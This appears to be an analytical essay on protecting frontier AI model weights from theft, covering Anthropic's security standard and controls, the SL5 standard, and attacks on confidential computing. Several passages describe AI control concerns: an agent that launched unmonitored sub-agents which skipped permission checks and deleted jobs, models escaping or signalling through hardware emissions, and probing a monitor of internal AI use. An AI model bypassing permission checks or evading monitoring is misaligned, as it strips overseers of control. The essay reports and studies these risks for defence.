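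Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a misleading term because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 would therefore not cover theft by an engineer in a position like Linwei Ding's if he worked on those systems, however clumsy the theft. The insiders it does cover are mainly employees with no way to get access to the weights, who are the least dangerous. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders with real access, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

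The standard changed again in February 2026. Earlier editions of the policy had set both general goals and lists of required controls. Anthropic kept the goals but dropped the lists, which it had found "overly rigid". Security teams need freedom to replace a control that no longer works, but an outsider can more easily check whether a company has a listed control than whether it protects its weights well against most attackers.

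Both changes gave Anthropic more room to decide whether it meets its own standard. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, the blogger thezvi (2026) makes a related complaint about the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities. He expects Anthropic and its competitors to change a rule when a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, so he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He also credits Anthropic with disclosing much that it could have kept private.

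### The ten controls

Anthropic plans for six kinds of attack on its weights: takeover of employees' devices, supply-chain attacks, physical attacks, compromise of its cloud systems, misuse of one account to gain wider privileges, and removal of data. The February report lists ten notable controls against them. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) followed on 14 August and covers events up to 15 July. Its appendix on weight security lists the same ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the controls but redacted the caveats from the public version, which does not identify the six.

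The last column of the table is therefore not Anthropic's. It draws on the intrusions at other organisations and on how each control works.

| Control | What it does | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow down transfers out of sensitive environments | A thief who stays undetected for long enough |
| Two-person approval | A second employee must approve access to the weights | An attacker who controls both accounts, as in the second LiteLLM attack |
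| Approved software only | Employees' devices refuse to run anything else | Malicious code inside approved software, as in XZ Utils |
| Hardware security keys | Make fake login pages useless | Stolen session tokens |
| Approved devices only | Other machines cannot log in to systems that hold weights | Takeover of an approved device |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | A transfer that does not use cloud storage |
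| Hourly login for powerful cloud accounts | Shortens the use of a stolen credential | A backdoor that needs no login |
| Network segmentation | Limits lateral movement | Control of the layer that creates the segments, as at MITRE |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | Activity that resembles normal work, or machines that send no logs |
| Approved network locations | Reject sensitive operations that come from elsewhere | An intruder working from inside an approved location |

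These controls would probably have stopped some of the attackers described so far. The password Midnight Blizzard guessed would have been useless against an account that required a hardware key and an approved device. The controls also support one another. A thief who steals an employee's token still has to use it from an approved location and within the hour.

The ten controls on Anthropic's published list are mostly good versions of ordinary measures. The list does not include an insider threat programme, a test in which outsiders try to steal the weights, or confidential computing, which many of RAND's experts considered the best next step in 2024. Anthropic may have all three, since it calls the listed controls "notable" and does not claim that the list is complete. But the published list is closer to what RAND asks for against criminals than against intelligence agencies.

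Anthropic agrees with that assessment. In February it wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In August, according to ai.rud.is, it added that no frontier developer currently stops such attackers. What Anthropic says about its own defences deserves a good deal of trust because the admission is against its interest. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, since it cannot inspect their systems and has a reason to present the gap as industry-wide.

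The August appendix also gives three reasons why protecting the weights is getting harder. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Models improve faster than defences, so more attackers become capable of stealing weights. Tighter controls on distillation and anonymous use make theft more attractive by comparison.

### How long a theft would take

Egress limits come first on Anthropic's list, and of the controls there, they are the one whose effect outsiders can best calculate. The time a thief needs is the size of the files in bits divided by the rate at which data can leave. One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours to leave at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

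| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | The same weights compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabit per second, ten exits | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second, one exit | 93 days | 23 days |

Anthropic has not published its limits. It describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so copying one of its models in full would take several times as long.

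Compression helps the thief because weights contain more precision than a model needs. Developers often store each number in 16 bits. Rounding it to 4 bits cuts the files to a quarter of their size and usually lowers the model's quality somewhat, which a thief may accept. But the thief would have to do the rounding inside the company's network, where processing terabytes could set off an alarm.

A thief can also save time by sending data through several exits at once. If the thief controls ten machines that can each send 1 megabit per second, the 93 days shrink to about nine. A limit on the whole network's outgoing traffic prevents this, but only if every route out passes through it, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building. A company that runs its models in several data centres also has to copy new weights to each of them, so some routes must be able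 to carry terabytes quickly, and those routes need separate protection.

How long the thief goes unnoticed matters just as much. The median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases for 2025 was 122 days, long enough for about 1.3 terabytes to leave through a single exit at 1 megabit per second. Intruders with the BRICKSTORM backdoor went undetected for nearly 400 days, in which about 4.3 terabytes could leave at the same rate, perhaps a whole frontier model. Most of those victims probably watched their networks less closely than a lab watches its weights. Still, a limit of this kind only delays the theft, and somebody has to find the intruder before it is complete. Anthropic claims only that its limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

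The calculation also depends on the thief being unable to change the limit. Anthropic describes its restrictions as network-level, so they may lack the hardware enforcement that RAND asks for at SL4.

A model's answers have to leave the network to reach customers, and a thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in them. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg and colleagues recompute a model's answers to check for hidden data, and estimate that this would slow the thief more than 200-fold on one open-weight model.

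### The cloud providers' own staff

Anthropic does much of its computing on other companies' machines. According to the February report, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Copies of the weights therefore have to be in data centres that Anthropic does not run.

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably violating its own security policy because of its cloud providers. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage. The cloud providers are corporations, some of them build competing models, and some of their employees can physically reach the servers or control the software that Anthropic's runs on. Habryka reasoned that Anthropic would have to withstand a determined team inside Google or Amazon to keep its promise,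 and he thought it very unlikely that it could.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it runs its models, including the clouds, and has made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

The reply covers whether the rules apply, but not whether they work against the people who operate the machines. Several of the ten controls seem to depend on the cloud provider. For example, Anthropic uses the provider's own policy system to keep weights out of unapproved storage, and an administrator at the provider with enough rights might be able to override it. Confidential computing is meant to address this problem.

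The accusation that Anthropic has violated its own promise is harder to sustain. Anthropic promises to protect its weights against "most" attackers, which leaves room for exceptions, and a large cloud provider that stole from a customer would risk its whole business. A disloyal employee of the provider, or an intruder in its systems like Storm-0558 at Microsoft, is a more likely danger than theft by the provider itself. Google can keep its models in its own data centres, but it then has to worry about its own large workforce, which included Ding.

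### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April 2026, around the time it announced Mythos Preview. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because well-resourced attackers now had more reason to steal its models and it was running AI agents internally on a scale its access controls and monitoring were not built for. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the model, disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company did not consider these errors a serious danger with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

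Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the results. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other changes, Anthropic:

- reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data;
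- set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default;
- required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating;
- retired old configurations and shared services;
- expanded the monitoring of individual machines.

Blocking outgoing traffic by default probably protects the weights most, since it leaves fewer ways a thief could send them out. Reducing the number of accounts with standing access would also help substantially, but Anthropic does not say how many there were before or after the reduction. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close the company is to the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted.

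The effort also addressed threats from Anthropic's own models, which RAND's 2024 scale did not cover. Anthropic now has to stop its models from breaking out of its systems and stop attackers from turning them against the company. The August report describes weight security as one of the barriers that could block a misbehaving model.

One incident in that report shows how an AI agent can create the same problems as a careless insider. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, so staff learned of them from the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no records to confirm this.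 It says that newer controls would very likely have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still misses some employees and some work on sensitive clusters. The account on ai.rud.is does not suggest that anyone copied weights, but an intruder who took over such an agent could have worked without leaving a record.

Anthropic has since disclosed, in its filing for a stock market listing, that it delayed the main training of a new frontier model for more than a month to improve protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead.

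On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its latest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the release was delayed, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the training was. The delay was partly meant to prevent unauthorised hacking by the model, so it is less direct evidence about protecting weights. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

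These decisions are more convincing than a list of controls because they took Anthropic time and money. A company also has legal reasons to be accurate in a filing to investors. But a company that postpones training to improve its protection has presumably judged that protection inadequate for the next model. No public information shows whether a month was enough to make it adequate.

### What the other companies promise

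OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks that, like Anthropic's policy, link safeguards to a model's abilities. The companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each edition. The entries for these four companies come from their 2025 frameworks.

| Company and document | Attackers covered | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Risk Report*, February 2026 | Most non-state attackers; excludes states that target the company and insiders with access to the weights | Ten named controls |
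| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No particular class of attacker; requires stronger security for models with "High" capability | General types of control; a promise of regular outside audits, with public summaries where appropriate |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Recommends protection roughly equal to RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model's abilities | No public proof that it has reached a given level |
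| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | No particular class of attacker; promises protection against hacking and theft for its more dangerous models | Few details of the controls |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Motivated attackers other than states | A statement that its security is sufficient |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest for outsiders to judge because it uses security levels that RAND has defined. It recommends only SL2 at several thresholds, including those for models that could help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, and recommends SL4 only for models that could automate AI research. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and the company points out that strict security at one developer achieves less if others do not follow.

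xAI's promise resembles Anthropic's in leaving out states, but xAI offers much less support for it. OpenAI's framework could in principle lead to stronger protection than either, since it does not exclude any attacker. For the same reason, nobody could easily show that OpenAI had broken it. A company that lists its exclusions, as Anthropic does, makes itself easier to criticise, and it would be a mistake to conclude from this that its security is worse.

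### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its request for comment.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has studied the two companies' security and gave the newspaper a similar assessment under her own name. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what it would take to stop a highly capable state such as China. UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese summary of the article,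 reports that security experts attribute the gap to cost, competition and too little government involvement. Rosen said that stronger protection would slow down work on the models and have a real economic cost.

Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, and that the problem needs continued cooperation between companies and governments. According to Gupta, it did not dispute the rating. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs could do much more and should be required to.

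Anthropic's own reports make the rating of "at or just below" SL3 plausible, even without the anonymous sources. The company says it cannot stop states that target it, which rules out SL4, and its standard excludes the insiders that SL3 is supposed to stop. The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner and comes mainly from the two unnamed people and Rosen.

Neither Gupta nor Daily Sabah names the assessors or explains how they tested the companies. A single rating can also hide differences within a company, because RAND's benchmarks cover five settings and a company could be well above SL3 in one and below it in another. A thief needs only the least protected copy of the weights, so a company that had introduced nine-tenths of the controls might fairly be described as "just below SL3" yet stop far fewer criminals than the phrase suggests.

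### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can compare successive editions of a company's policy to see which attackers it no longer covers, compare published controls with RAND's benchmarks, and check the company's claims against incidents that later come to light. For example, Anthropic took about two weeks to find out that contractors were using Mythos Preview without permission, then cut them off within 90 minutes. The contractors were working in a supplier's environment, so the delay is weaker evidence of how fast Anthropic would notice an intruder near the weights.

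The company keeps secret the facts that would settle most of the questions, including the rate of the egress limits, the number of people with access, the arrangements with cloud providers and the caveats on six of the ten controls. Secrecy about some of these is reasonable, since an attacker could use them to plan a theft. But readers then have to trust the company on the points where its defences may be weak.

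Independent reviewers could read this material in confidence and publish a judgement. For its April report, Anthropic showed the redacted text to an internal testing team, its technical employees more broadly and some outside reviewers, and asked the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) published an outside review of part of the February report, but that part dealt with automated research, not the security of weights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when thezvi wrote his commentary.

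A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Anthropic had already tested that system itself, so the result is a good argument for having outsiders test the security of the weights too.

Certificates are a weaker substitute for testing whether the weights can be stolen. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with three common standards, SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. Auditors who apply these standards mainly check whether a company manages its risks in an orderly way and follows its own procedures, and they do not usually try to steal anything themselves.

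Hiring a team to try to copy the weights, within an agreed budget and time limit, would provide better evidence. RAND already asks for an elite outside team at SL3. The company could publish the team's resources, how far it got and how long staff took to notice, without revealing the route it took. If a team with a criminal group's resources failed, that would support a claim to SL3, but an intelligence agency might still succeed.

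## What protection against the most capable states would take

RAND's 2024 study described SL5, its highest level of defence, only in outline. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the first standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and has about 100 technical participants from frontier labs, government and data-centre companies. The contributors they thank include Jason Clinton of Anthropic, OpenAI head of security Dane Stuckey and former NSA cybersecurity director Rob Joyce. This suggests that people at the labs helped with the standard, but contributors do not necessarily endorse it, and it is not binding.

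### Controls that take years to prepare

The draft of March 2026 contains 43 controls in ten families. It is an overlay on Special Publication 800-53, the government catalogue that RAND also adapted for SL3. The overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds instructions or fills in blanks, so a security team that already uses the catalogue can see at once what SL5 adds. For example, the catalogue requires entrances with two interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses, while the overlay requires them at every entrance and exit of the protected area.

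| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people must approve operations on the weights |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software may run |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity before they exchange data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Shielding against leaked signals |
| Programme management | 1 | An insider threat programme |
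| Personnel security | 3 | Repeated background checks |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts that demand security features in AI chips |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | X-ray and electrical inspection of components |
| System and communications protection | 11 | A hardware limit on outgoing data |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips reject unsigned code |

These controls are only part of SL5, since RAND's framework for the much lower SL3 already has 262. For most of the rest, the Task Force plans to build on IL6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US Department of Defense's standard for cloud services that handle secret information.

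Thiergart and colleagues started with the measures that take longest. A company can change a login rule within days, but it cannot easily add shielding to a finished data centre or a security feature to a chip already in production. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This is consistent with RAND's 2024 estimate of five years.

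They focus mainly on a lab whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, because whoever stole such a model could use it to build better ones. OpenAI has said it expects automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that housed the project, writes on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that automated research will probably arrive before SL5 unless the labs change course.

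### Isolated networks and narrow exits

An SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. Attackers could not probe it from the internet, the way they probed MITRE's gateway, or log in from abroad with a stolen token. The network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for machines that need the weights, for example to train a model, run it or study its internal calculations. Only tested and signed programs may run in an enclave. An intruder who reached the wider network would still have to get past the enclave's boundary.

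Each enclave has to fit into one building, and no cable may connect two enclaves directly. Staff must carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that each site could instead train separately and exchange its updates by drive once a day. Ordinary traffic between sites may use a cable, but it must pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this arrangement could withstand a state.

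Some data must leave an enclave or the model would be useless. The standard therefore uses hardware to cap the rate of outgoing data, as RAND already recommended for SL4. The cap should hold even if an intruder controls the enclave's software undetected. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the rate. To make copying two terabytes take ten years, a lab would have to limit an enclave to about 6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 1,600 tokens a second shared among all its users.

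A lab can get more from the limited output the cap allows by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, combining many results into one, or releasing only an experiment's plan for weaker models outside to carry out. The cap doesn't protect the weights if the necessary output is about as large as they are. It also does little to protect algorithmic insights.

### Shielding

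Shielding guards against side-channel attacks that use a computer's radio waves or changes in its power draw. The American government calls protection against such leaks TEMPEST. The standard requires it throughout the Red Zones, the protected rooms that contain every machine on the SL5 network. Their walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, usually without windows, and their power supply is filtered. The standard also forbids wireless devices, cameras and microphones in these rooms.

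In the enclaves, the racks that process the weights need their own shielding that reduces signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The shielding is partly a precaution against the model, which might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

Shielding is expensive to add later, and it affects offices as well as data centres. A researcher in San Francisco who wants access to the SL5 network has to work in a Red Zone, without a phone or video calls. RAND's experts thought the most capable states were considerably more likely to succeed with bribery than with a side-channel attack. A lab with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more by starting with controls on its staff, but construction schedules force it to decide on shielding early. The Task Force has not yet decided whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels of shielding.

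### Vetted staff and two-person rules

A state can bribe an employee or get an agent hired. The standard divides jobs into five sensitivity levels to make both harder. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth they also announce their travel, and at the fifth they accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

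Only people at the fifth level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. One of them must also take part in approving any operation on the weights. A spy would therefore need an accomplice or a careless colleague. At Google, a colleague agreed to scan Linwei Ding's badge for him, so the second person's diligence matters as much as the rule. The interlocking doors, with sensors and a multifactor login, are meant to stop people from scanning a badge for someone else.

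These rules would be hard on AI companies. In *Security*, a talk given a year before the standard, Thiergart (2025) described her own impressions from dealing with the companies. She said that a large share of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and that government clearances take too long for the industry. She thought that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and she did not expect the best engineers to move to the desert to be near a data centre.

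Private vetting is also weaker than government vetting because a company can use only sources lawfully open to it. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor employees. In a revised text, the SL5 Task Force says people with unescorted access to the enclaves could be vetted through a formal partnership with the government or under vetting levels set by the industry. It considers the partnership stronger, although a partnership may need new legal authority. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already mentions help with vetting, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

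### Checked hardware

Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every protection that relies on it. The standard therefore extends security checks to suppliers, their subcontractors and the engineers who design the parts. A lab keeps lists of approved makers, looks for counterfeits, inspects critical components with X-rays and electrical tests, and tests the security features of a sample of its AI chips before accepting a delivery.

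Inspecting a random sample of chips can miss tampering. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the lab inspects 500 at random. The sample has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

The main drawbacks are the time required and dependence on others. Chip makers have to include the features before they send a design to the factory, so a lab must negotiate years before it needs the chips. The standard calls for several suppliers "where feasible", which may not help much with advanced AI chips, because few companies make them. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States.

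### A working day

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a new model sometimes abandons long tasks. She leaves her phone outside and goes through the interlocking doors. If she lacks the highest clearance, a colleague who has it must stay with her. She writes a program to examine the model's internal calculations and tries it on a smaller model in the wider SL5 network, where untested code is allowed to run on confined machines.

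To use the program on the real weights, she has to submit it for testing and signing, because nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave. The signed program then goes into the enclave, and a summary of the results comes back through the capped exit. Both stay within the SL5 network. Work that takes an afternoon elsewhere could take days, because the full record of the model's calculations may be far too large for the exit. If she has another question after reading the summary, she has to write another program and wait for another signature.

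A new version of an open-source library first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems, where automatic tools scan it and people review what the tools flag. If it passes, it crosses the outer boundary into the SL5 network. It needs further tests and a signature before it can enter an enclave.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that current screening for malicious content is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. It would probably have missed the XZ backdoor. On an isolated network, though, the attacker could not have connected to use the backdoor. Malicious code that spoils a training run would need no connection, so isolation protects less against sabotage than against theft.

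Experience in classified networks also suggests that the checks at such a boundary are uneven. According to an article in Intelligence Community News, AI coding assistants choose outside packages using outdated information about which ones exist, and cannot tell a genuine package from a recent imitation. Programmers used to provide a small check when they typed the package name themselves, and nothing has replaced that check.

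When a customer asks the company's chatbot a question, a model on ordinary internet-connected servers answers it. The question never enters the SL5 network, which has no public services. To sell the new model in the same way, the company would have to take a copy out of the enclave, presumably on an encrypted drive with two people's approval, and that copy would have weaker protection.

SL5 in its present form can therefore protect a model only while the company keeps it for internal use. The standard leaves outside customers on less protected systems. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could keep serving users at SL5. She and her colleagues expect this to matter less as automated research becomes worth more to a lab than sales. They may be right, but a lab that depends on sales to pay for its computers cannot keep its best model to itself for long.

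### What confidential computing promises

Under confidential computing, the processor encrypts whatever it writes to main memory outside its protected area. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the hardware and the program running on it. A lab that rents computers would check the attestation before sending the key to its weights. The cloud company's staff could switch the machine off, but they should not be able to read the weights.

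Confidential computing addresses the risk from cloud providers' own employees. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures.

### The attacks of 2025

Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack on current Intel and AMD server processors in October 2025 and describe it in *TEE.fail* (2026). They put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. They also controlled the operating system, so they could steer the data they wanted through that module.

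The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. When the processor signs an attestation, it fills a table with values that the researchers could calculate, then looks up entries in an order that depends on a secret number. The researchers observed a single signing operation and matched the encrypted text of each lookup to an entry in the table. This revealed the secret number piece by piece, and they used it to calculate the processor's signing key.

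With the key, they could forge attestations for any machine, and they passed Nvidia's check for confidential computing while running programs with no protection. An attacker could extract a key from its own server without entering the lab's data centre, then present a forged attestation and receive the weights' decryption key. This would work unless the lab accepted only specific processors that it knew were in its buildings.

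The interposer cost less than $1,000 to build with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) calls it a three-minute attack. The researchers stole keys and other small secrets but did not try to copy a large model's weights, which would take much longer through one memory module.

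Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier and worked only on the older DDR4 memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker exploit the same predictable encryption. SecurityWeek reported that its discoverers thought disloyal cloud employees, data-centre technicians or the police could carry it out, or that someone could tamper with memory modules before delivery. A state could use any of these routes.

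The makers do not regard this as a fault in their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures, because the technology is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Nvidia acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

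Intel has told the researchers that no update can change the encryption in existing processors. Its earlier processors for personal computers varied the encryption with each write to memory but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this safeguard from the server versions so that they could protect up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

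The makers are right that their customers can guard the building instead, and confidential computing remains useful against an intruder who has only software access. But the technology appeals to labs that rent computers because they do not want to trust the people in the building, so the attacks remove much of the benefit for them. An SL5 lab loses less, since two cleared people would have to let the attacker reach the machine.

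No commercial AI chip yet meets all of the standard's requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's protected area to isolate memory and check code, so an attacker who compromises the processor also weakens the AI chip's protection. They want the AI chip to control its own memory, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering, perhaps by erasing its secrets when someone opens it. They also want it to stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a forbidden one, such as copying out the weights in pieces. A research design called Ascend-CC removes the need for users to trust the main processor.

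### A hardware module for weights

Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth in importance. This specialised device would protect weights against theft and misuse. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in comparable devices, which sign messages without releasing the key.

Weights are harder to protect this way than keys. A key takes up a few dozen bytes, and a small chip can perform every operation that uses it, while a frontier model needs many powerful chips working together. The module would have to enclose all of them or pass encrypted weights between them, and technicians would still need to cool and repair the hardware. A module that did this well would depend less on the operator's honesty than today's processors do. The ranking shows that experts want such a module, but it is not evidence that anyone can build one by 2028.

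### Whether SL5 is attainable

Sceptics argue that no organisation can keep model weights safe from a top-priority state operation for years while using them every day. People have to maintain the machines, programs have to read the weights and results have to leave the system, so an attacker with enough time will find a person or a process to exploit. Published plans also leave out some techniques that intelligence services use. Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 were similarly pessimistic.

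RAND's definition of SL5 requires only that a system can plausibly be claimed to stop most operations by the most capable states. If three independent operations target the same lab and each has a 20 per cent chance of success, the system will probably stop any given one, but there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A sceptic could therefore be right that the weights will eventually leak even if the system deserves its SL5 rating.

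How much that matters depends on how long the weights need protecting. A model may lose most of its value once better ones are widely available, so a defence that holds for only a year or two could still be worth paying for. Thiergart's own argument rests partly on delaying attackers and making attacks much more expensive, which she thinks labs can do. She does not believe that anyone could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely. Algorithmic insights stay useful for longer than weights, so the sceptics' case is stronger for them.

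The two sides may also have different attackers in mind. A government that considered a model essential to its survival might spend more than RAND assumes for an OC5 operation, or use force. Neither RAND's benchmark nor the standard covers either case.

The sceptics' more practical objection is that companies will refuse the strictest measures, adopt weaker ones and call them equivalent. The standard already makes some concessions of this kind. A company's own security chief certifies its buildings, whereas a government agency would certify a secret facility. Private vetting replaces a security clearance, and commercial encryption devices replace the stronger ones reserved for the government and its contractors. Thiergart and colleagues disclose these substitutions and list several as open questions, but a company could still adopt the weaker version and advertise that it meets SL5.

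Nobody has yet published a test of a complete SL5 facility. Thiergart now runs a separate organisation, also named Security Level 5, which is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme she once attended. Outsiders would learn more about whether SL5 is attainable from attempts to steal a dummy model from one of these data centres than from further argument, though the attempts would not settle how well it would withstand a state that hides its best techniques.

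### Who would bear the cost

The standard does not estimate how much compliance would cost. Its main drawback is probably that it would slow research, because researchers would have to wait for code to be signed, work without the internet and share fewer ideas across teams. If SL5 made research 20 per cent slower (an invented figure), a lab would need 15 months to do a year's work. If only one lab adopted SL5, it would fall behind its competitors, while the whole country, and perhaps other countries, would benefit from the lower risk of theft.

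The Task Force hopes to limit this loss by having labs build the facilities and order the chips now, but work under the strict rules only once their models become dangerous enough. This would postpone most of the slowdown but leave labs exposed in the meantime. Adopting SL5 later would not remove a spy a lab had already hired or undo the theft of its methods.

Employees would also have to accept monitoring and limits on travel and later jobs, and some foreign researchers might lose access to the work they were hired to do. Chip makers would have to design features that few of their customers want. The labs' customers would wait longer for the best models or never get them. Because so much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

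## What governments could do, and what the law already requires

In an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the American government spend two to three years preparing for SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states. The government would develop the tools and build the first facilities, so that companies or agencies could use them quickly if a model became important enough to national security. He does not ask labs to adopt all of SL5 now.

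### Why a company will spend too little

A lab has good reasons to protect its weights, but it bears only part of the harm if someone steals them. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor in an AI system so that it can exploit the backdoor in a war. The backdoor does not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the lab $2 billion in lost sales and everyone else $18 billion, mainly through cyberattacks. A security measure costs $500 million and lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The lab avoids an expected loss of $200 million, so it loses money by adopting the measure. For society, the measure prevents an expected loss of $2 billion, four times what it costs. Making the lab pay for all the damage would correct this in principle, but victims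 might never trace the harm to a secret theft, and the damage could exceed what the lab can pay.

Competition widens the gap, because a lab that adopts strict security on its own falls behind the others. A rule that applied to every American lab would remove this disadvantage between American labs, but not against foreign developers.

Anthropic has already delayed training to improve its security, so labs will make some security improvements unprompted. If the economic argument is right, they will still do less than they should, and the shortfall will grow as models become more dangerous to other people.

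### The sprint

Nevo wants two White House bodies, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, to coordinate the work. The table lists the main steps. DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency, and CAISI is the government's centre for testing AI.

| Area | Main steps | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code that labs use, replace insecure parts, and prove mathematically that programs behave as specified | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
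| Hardware | Share the government's anti-tamper technology, fund more secure components, map the supply chain | CISA or CAISI, DARPA, National Science Foundation, Commerce Department |
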